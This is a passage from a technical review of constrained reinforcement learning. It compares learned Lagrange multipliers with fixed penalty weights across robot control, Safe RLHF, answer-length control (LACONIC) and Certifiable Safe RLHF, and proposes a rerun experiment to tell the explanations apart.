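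The version with a learned weight broke a temperature limit 0.15% of the time across 30 test episodes. The rate was 37% with a fixed weight of 0.1 and 9% with 0.2. Fixed weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gave rates of 0.39%, 0.33% and 0.49%.

Sun and colleagues note that the fixed weights 0.4 and 0.5 "happened to be close to the learned values". If only the final weight mattered, these runs should have done about as well as the learned one. They did slightly worse, which could mean that it helps to learn to follow demand first and the temperature limits later. But the learned run differs from the run at 0.4 by only 0.18 percentage points, and the runs at 0.4 and 0.5 differ by almost as much, in the opposite direction from what a heavier penalty should produce. Random variation between runs could account for both gaps. The learned run may also have benefited from being able to give its two constraints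 different weights, since each baseline is described by a single value.

Dai and colleagues made a similar comparison for *Safe RLHF*, training Alpaca-7B with fixed weights on the harm score from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the learned multiplier. The weights they tried were widely spaced, though, and a fixed weight doesn't take the harm threshold into account unless someone chooses it with the threshold in mind.

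### Learning the price of a long answer

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used a learned multiplier to shorten a language model's answers to mathematics problems. The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the average length must stay within a budget of B tokens. After each batch, with average length L̄, the multiplier changes by

λ ← clip(λ + η(L̄/B − 1), 0, Λ)

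where Λ is a ceiling. The policy trains with GRPO on the reward

r − λ max{0, (L − B)/B}

where L is the length of the individual answer. An answer within the budget therefore pays nothing.

An ordinary Lagrangian would keep rewarding shorter answers even after they were within the budget. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% before recovering. Ignoring the unused budget prevents this collapse but changes the problem being solved. They prove that, under idealised conditions, this change lowers accuracy by at most B/L_max, where B is the budget and L_max is the longest answer allowed. The guarantee is loose, since a budget of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000 would allow a drop of 25 percentage points.

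To test whether learning the multiplier mattered, they replaced it with three fixed values and kept the other settings the same. The budget was 1,000 tokens, and the starting model was DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The results are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weight on length | Correct answers | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 48.4% | 3,484 |
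| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Learned | 47.1% | 1,643 |

(Test answers could run to 32,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 in training, which may be why even the learned version exceeded its budget.)

The two smaller weights were too weak. The weight of 0.05 gave answers about as long as the learned multiplier's, but its accuracy was 5.5 points lower. This failure differs from the one in the robot tasks. If both policies are scored on the objective with the fixed weight of 0.05, the learned run's extra 115 tokens lower its score by roughly 0.05 × 0.115, equivalent to about 0.6 points of accuracy, which still leaves it nearly five points ahead. If that estimate is right, a better policy existed for the weight of 0.05, and training with that weight didn't find it.

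The run at 0.001 suggests the same thing. The length penalty could take at most 0.003 off the reward for any training answer, so a policy that maximised the combined reward exactly would lose at most 0.3 points of accuracy by shortening its answers. Accuracy actually fell by 1.6 points. The table gives no spread across seeds, so the drop could be noise, or it could be a side effect of the training method.

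GRPO's normalisation is one possible cause. In any group where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, it gives the push towards short answers full strength, however small the weight. A learned multiplier can reach zero, which removes that push. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because a weight of 0.001 would then have shortened answers nearly as much as 0.05 did.

Liu and colleagues conclude that adapting the multiplier during training is "essential" for controlling length reliably. They tested only three fixed values, with a fivefold gap between the last two, which is too few to establish this. But the learned rule needed little tuning. With a budget of 1,500, accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%, and average length between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens, when the rule's step size changed tenfold.

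### A fixed penalty that acts only on violation

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against learning the multiplier at all. Their objection is that Lagrangian guarantees hold only on average over the policies seen in training, and nobody can average the parameters of a large model. They instead maximise

v_0(π) − λ max{0, c(π) − d}

where c(π) is the average harm score, d is its limit and λ is fixed. The penalty applies only when the average exceeds the limit.

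They prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible task reward, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much task reward as the constrained optimum. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would score below R_max − λε, which is at most zero. The constrained optimum incurs no penalty, so it would score higher as long as its task reward isn't negative. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, the minimum λ in this argument doubles.

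Where a saddle point exists, any λ above the optimal multiplier λ⋆ ensures that a policy exceeding the limit scores below the best policy that respects it. Exceeding the limit by δ can add at most λ⋆δ to the task reward, but the penalty subtracts λδ. Optimisation theory calls such penalties exact for this reason. In the two-response problem, the objective becomes p − λ max{0, p − 0.4}. With λ = 2, it rises until p = 0.4 and then falls, so its only maximum is the correct policy.

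Like the squared penalty, this one depends on the average over many replies, so the weight on harm varies between policy updates. It is λ when the batch's average harm exceeds the limit and zero otherwise. A learned multiplier capped at λ would behave the same way if it adjusted instantly. The method is therefore closer to joint training than its description suggests, and resembles the fast multiplier that Szepesvári recommends.

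A very large penalty guarantees the constraint more firmly for an ideal optimiser, but because it switches on abruptly, it makes an optimiser with finite steps too cautious. In the two-response problem with a policy step size of 0.01 and λ = 20, the chance of picking A rises by 0.01 per step until it passes 0.4, and the penalty then lowers it by 0.19. Over a full cycle it averages about 0.315, so 68.5% of replies are brief when the constraint requires only 60%. With λ = 2, the average is 0.405.

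Pandit and colleagues similarly found that with λ = 30, every response fell in the safe region, but many lost much of their helpfulness. Their main experiments used λ = 20.

They also replaced the harm model from Safe RLHF, which often penalised harmless answers for containing words such as "dangerous", with a classifier trained on direct labels of safe and unsafe answers. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained models with all four combinations. People then judged the models' responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers out of a model.

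| Harm model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty on violation | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | fixed penalty on violation | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty did better with either harm model, and the gain was larger with the new one. This is the clearest result against learned multipliers, but the two objectives did not penalise harm equally. In a separate test, Pandit and colleagues let the multiplier vary between 3 and 10, and many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. A penalty of 20 is at least twice as large as any multiplier in that range. The comparison also counts safe responses instead of checking each method against its own limit, so it favours a method that is more cautious than its limit requires.

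It is also unclear how often the penalty was switched off. The paper lists training limits of −0.4 and −0.5, but the new classifier's score is a probability and can't be negative. If the signs are right, no policy could meet these limits, and the method would reduce to a fixed weight of 20. A reversed sign seems more likely, since the paper elsewhere treats scores below 0.5 as safe.

The fixed penalty removes the need to average over training, but its guarantee applies to an exact optimum, which PPO may not reach. As Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, the limit still applies to the average over prompts and responses, so a model that meets it can give a dangerous answer to a particular jailbreak prompt.

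### What could produce an advantage?

The mechanism with the most support is that learning corrects a wrong or badly scaled weight. This explains the large failures at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 in the power plant, the extreme weights in Safe RLHF, and most of the robot results, where the runs with fixed weights missed their limits. Suitable weights are hard to guess, since λ* ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across the eight robot tasks at a cost limit of 25. A thorough enough search for a fixed weight could provide most of the same practical benefit, so the comparison depends on how many tuning runs each method gets. The variation between seeds is the only part such a search could not address.

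If training is choosing among tied policies, runs with the same fixed weight should end at opposite extremes near a tie, with few in between. The half-cheetah's cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428 fits this pattern, since three runs in ten with a cost of 950 and seven with a cost of zero would give about the same figures. A few failed runs could also produce them, and a smoothed average over ten seeds hides the difference. Plotting the seeds separately would help distinguish the two explanations. In language models trained with a KL penalty, exact ties shouldn't occur, although a weak penalty can leave the policy almost as sensitive to the weight.

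The LACONIC result is the best evidence that the path through training matters, because the run with a learned multiplier apparently beat a fixed-weight run on the fixed-weight run's own objective. Neither a tie nor a wrong weight could cause this. A multiplier that starts low lets the model learn the task before the constraint has much effect, and one that can fall to zero lets the model recover accuracy after it has learned to be brief. The power plant's rising multipliers fit the first part of this explanation, but the effect there is too small to separate from noise. The first version of Spoor and colleagues' paper shows that learned and fixed multipliers lead to different training curves, but not that the curves caused the difference in results.

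Learned multipliers may also depend less on the length of training. Only the dialogue experiments here test this, by tripling the length of their runs. The other studies train for a set number of steps. Except in the chatbot experiments, overoptimisation is also less likely in these studies because their rewards measure the task directly. A simulator computes how fast the robot ran, and a checker decides whether the answer is correct.

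The choice of checkpoint affects all of these explanations. Spoor and colleagues average cost and return over the last 5% of training, or 1.75 million steps. If a learned multiplier is still oscillating, costs above and below the limit can cancel out in that average. A developer who deploys the final policy may get a worse result than the average in the table, and one who uses separate test prompts to pick the best checkpoint may get a better one. Picking the best checkpoint would also help a fixed weight.

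### Rerunning with the learned weights

Extending the test suggested for the dialogue model could separate most of these explanations. An ordinary learned run first records its multipliers at every update. Three new runs then use the same starting model, data and optimiser, with fresh random seeds:

- one holds the multipliers at their recorded final values from the first step;
- one replays the recorded schedule, whatever its own scores are;
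- one learns its multipliers afresh, which shows how much results vary by chance.

If the original multipliers were still oscillating at the end, their average over the last few cycles should replace the final values. Each arm needs several seeds, because the differences in the power plant could have been due to chance.

If the run with multipliers held at their final values matches the fresh learned run, the benefit came from finding a good weight. If that run does worse but replaying the schedule does as well as the learned run, the order in which training applied the weights must have mattered. If both do worse, the multipliers have to respond to the scores of the run they are controlling.

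The two-response problem shows why a replay can fail. Suppose a learned run with a proportional term starts at p = 0.5 and settles at the correct 0.4, so its multipliers lower p by 0.1 in total. A new run that starts at 0.6 and replays those multipliers ends at 0.5, while one with λ fixed at 1 stays at 0.6. Only a run that keeps measuring its own score corrects the error. With a strong KL penalty, all three would end at the same policy if they trained for long enough.

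None of the comparisons here includes both controls. The power plant's fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.5 come close to the first by accident, and *ReLOAD*, which also trained agents with fixed multipliers, is a partial precedent on control tasks. LACONIC would suit the full test because its ablations took only 300 training steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it has a gap of several points to explain. Continuing every arm to 900 steps would also test whether the results depend on training length. If the run with fixed final values held up as well as the learned one, the learned run's robustness would have come from the weight itself.
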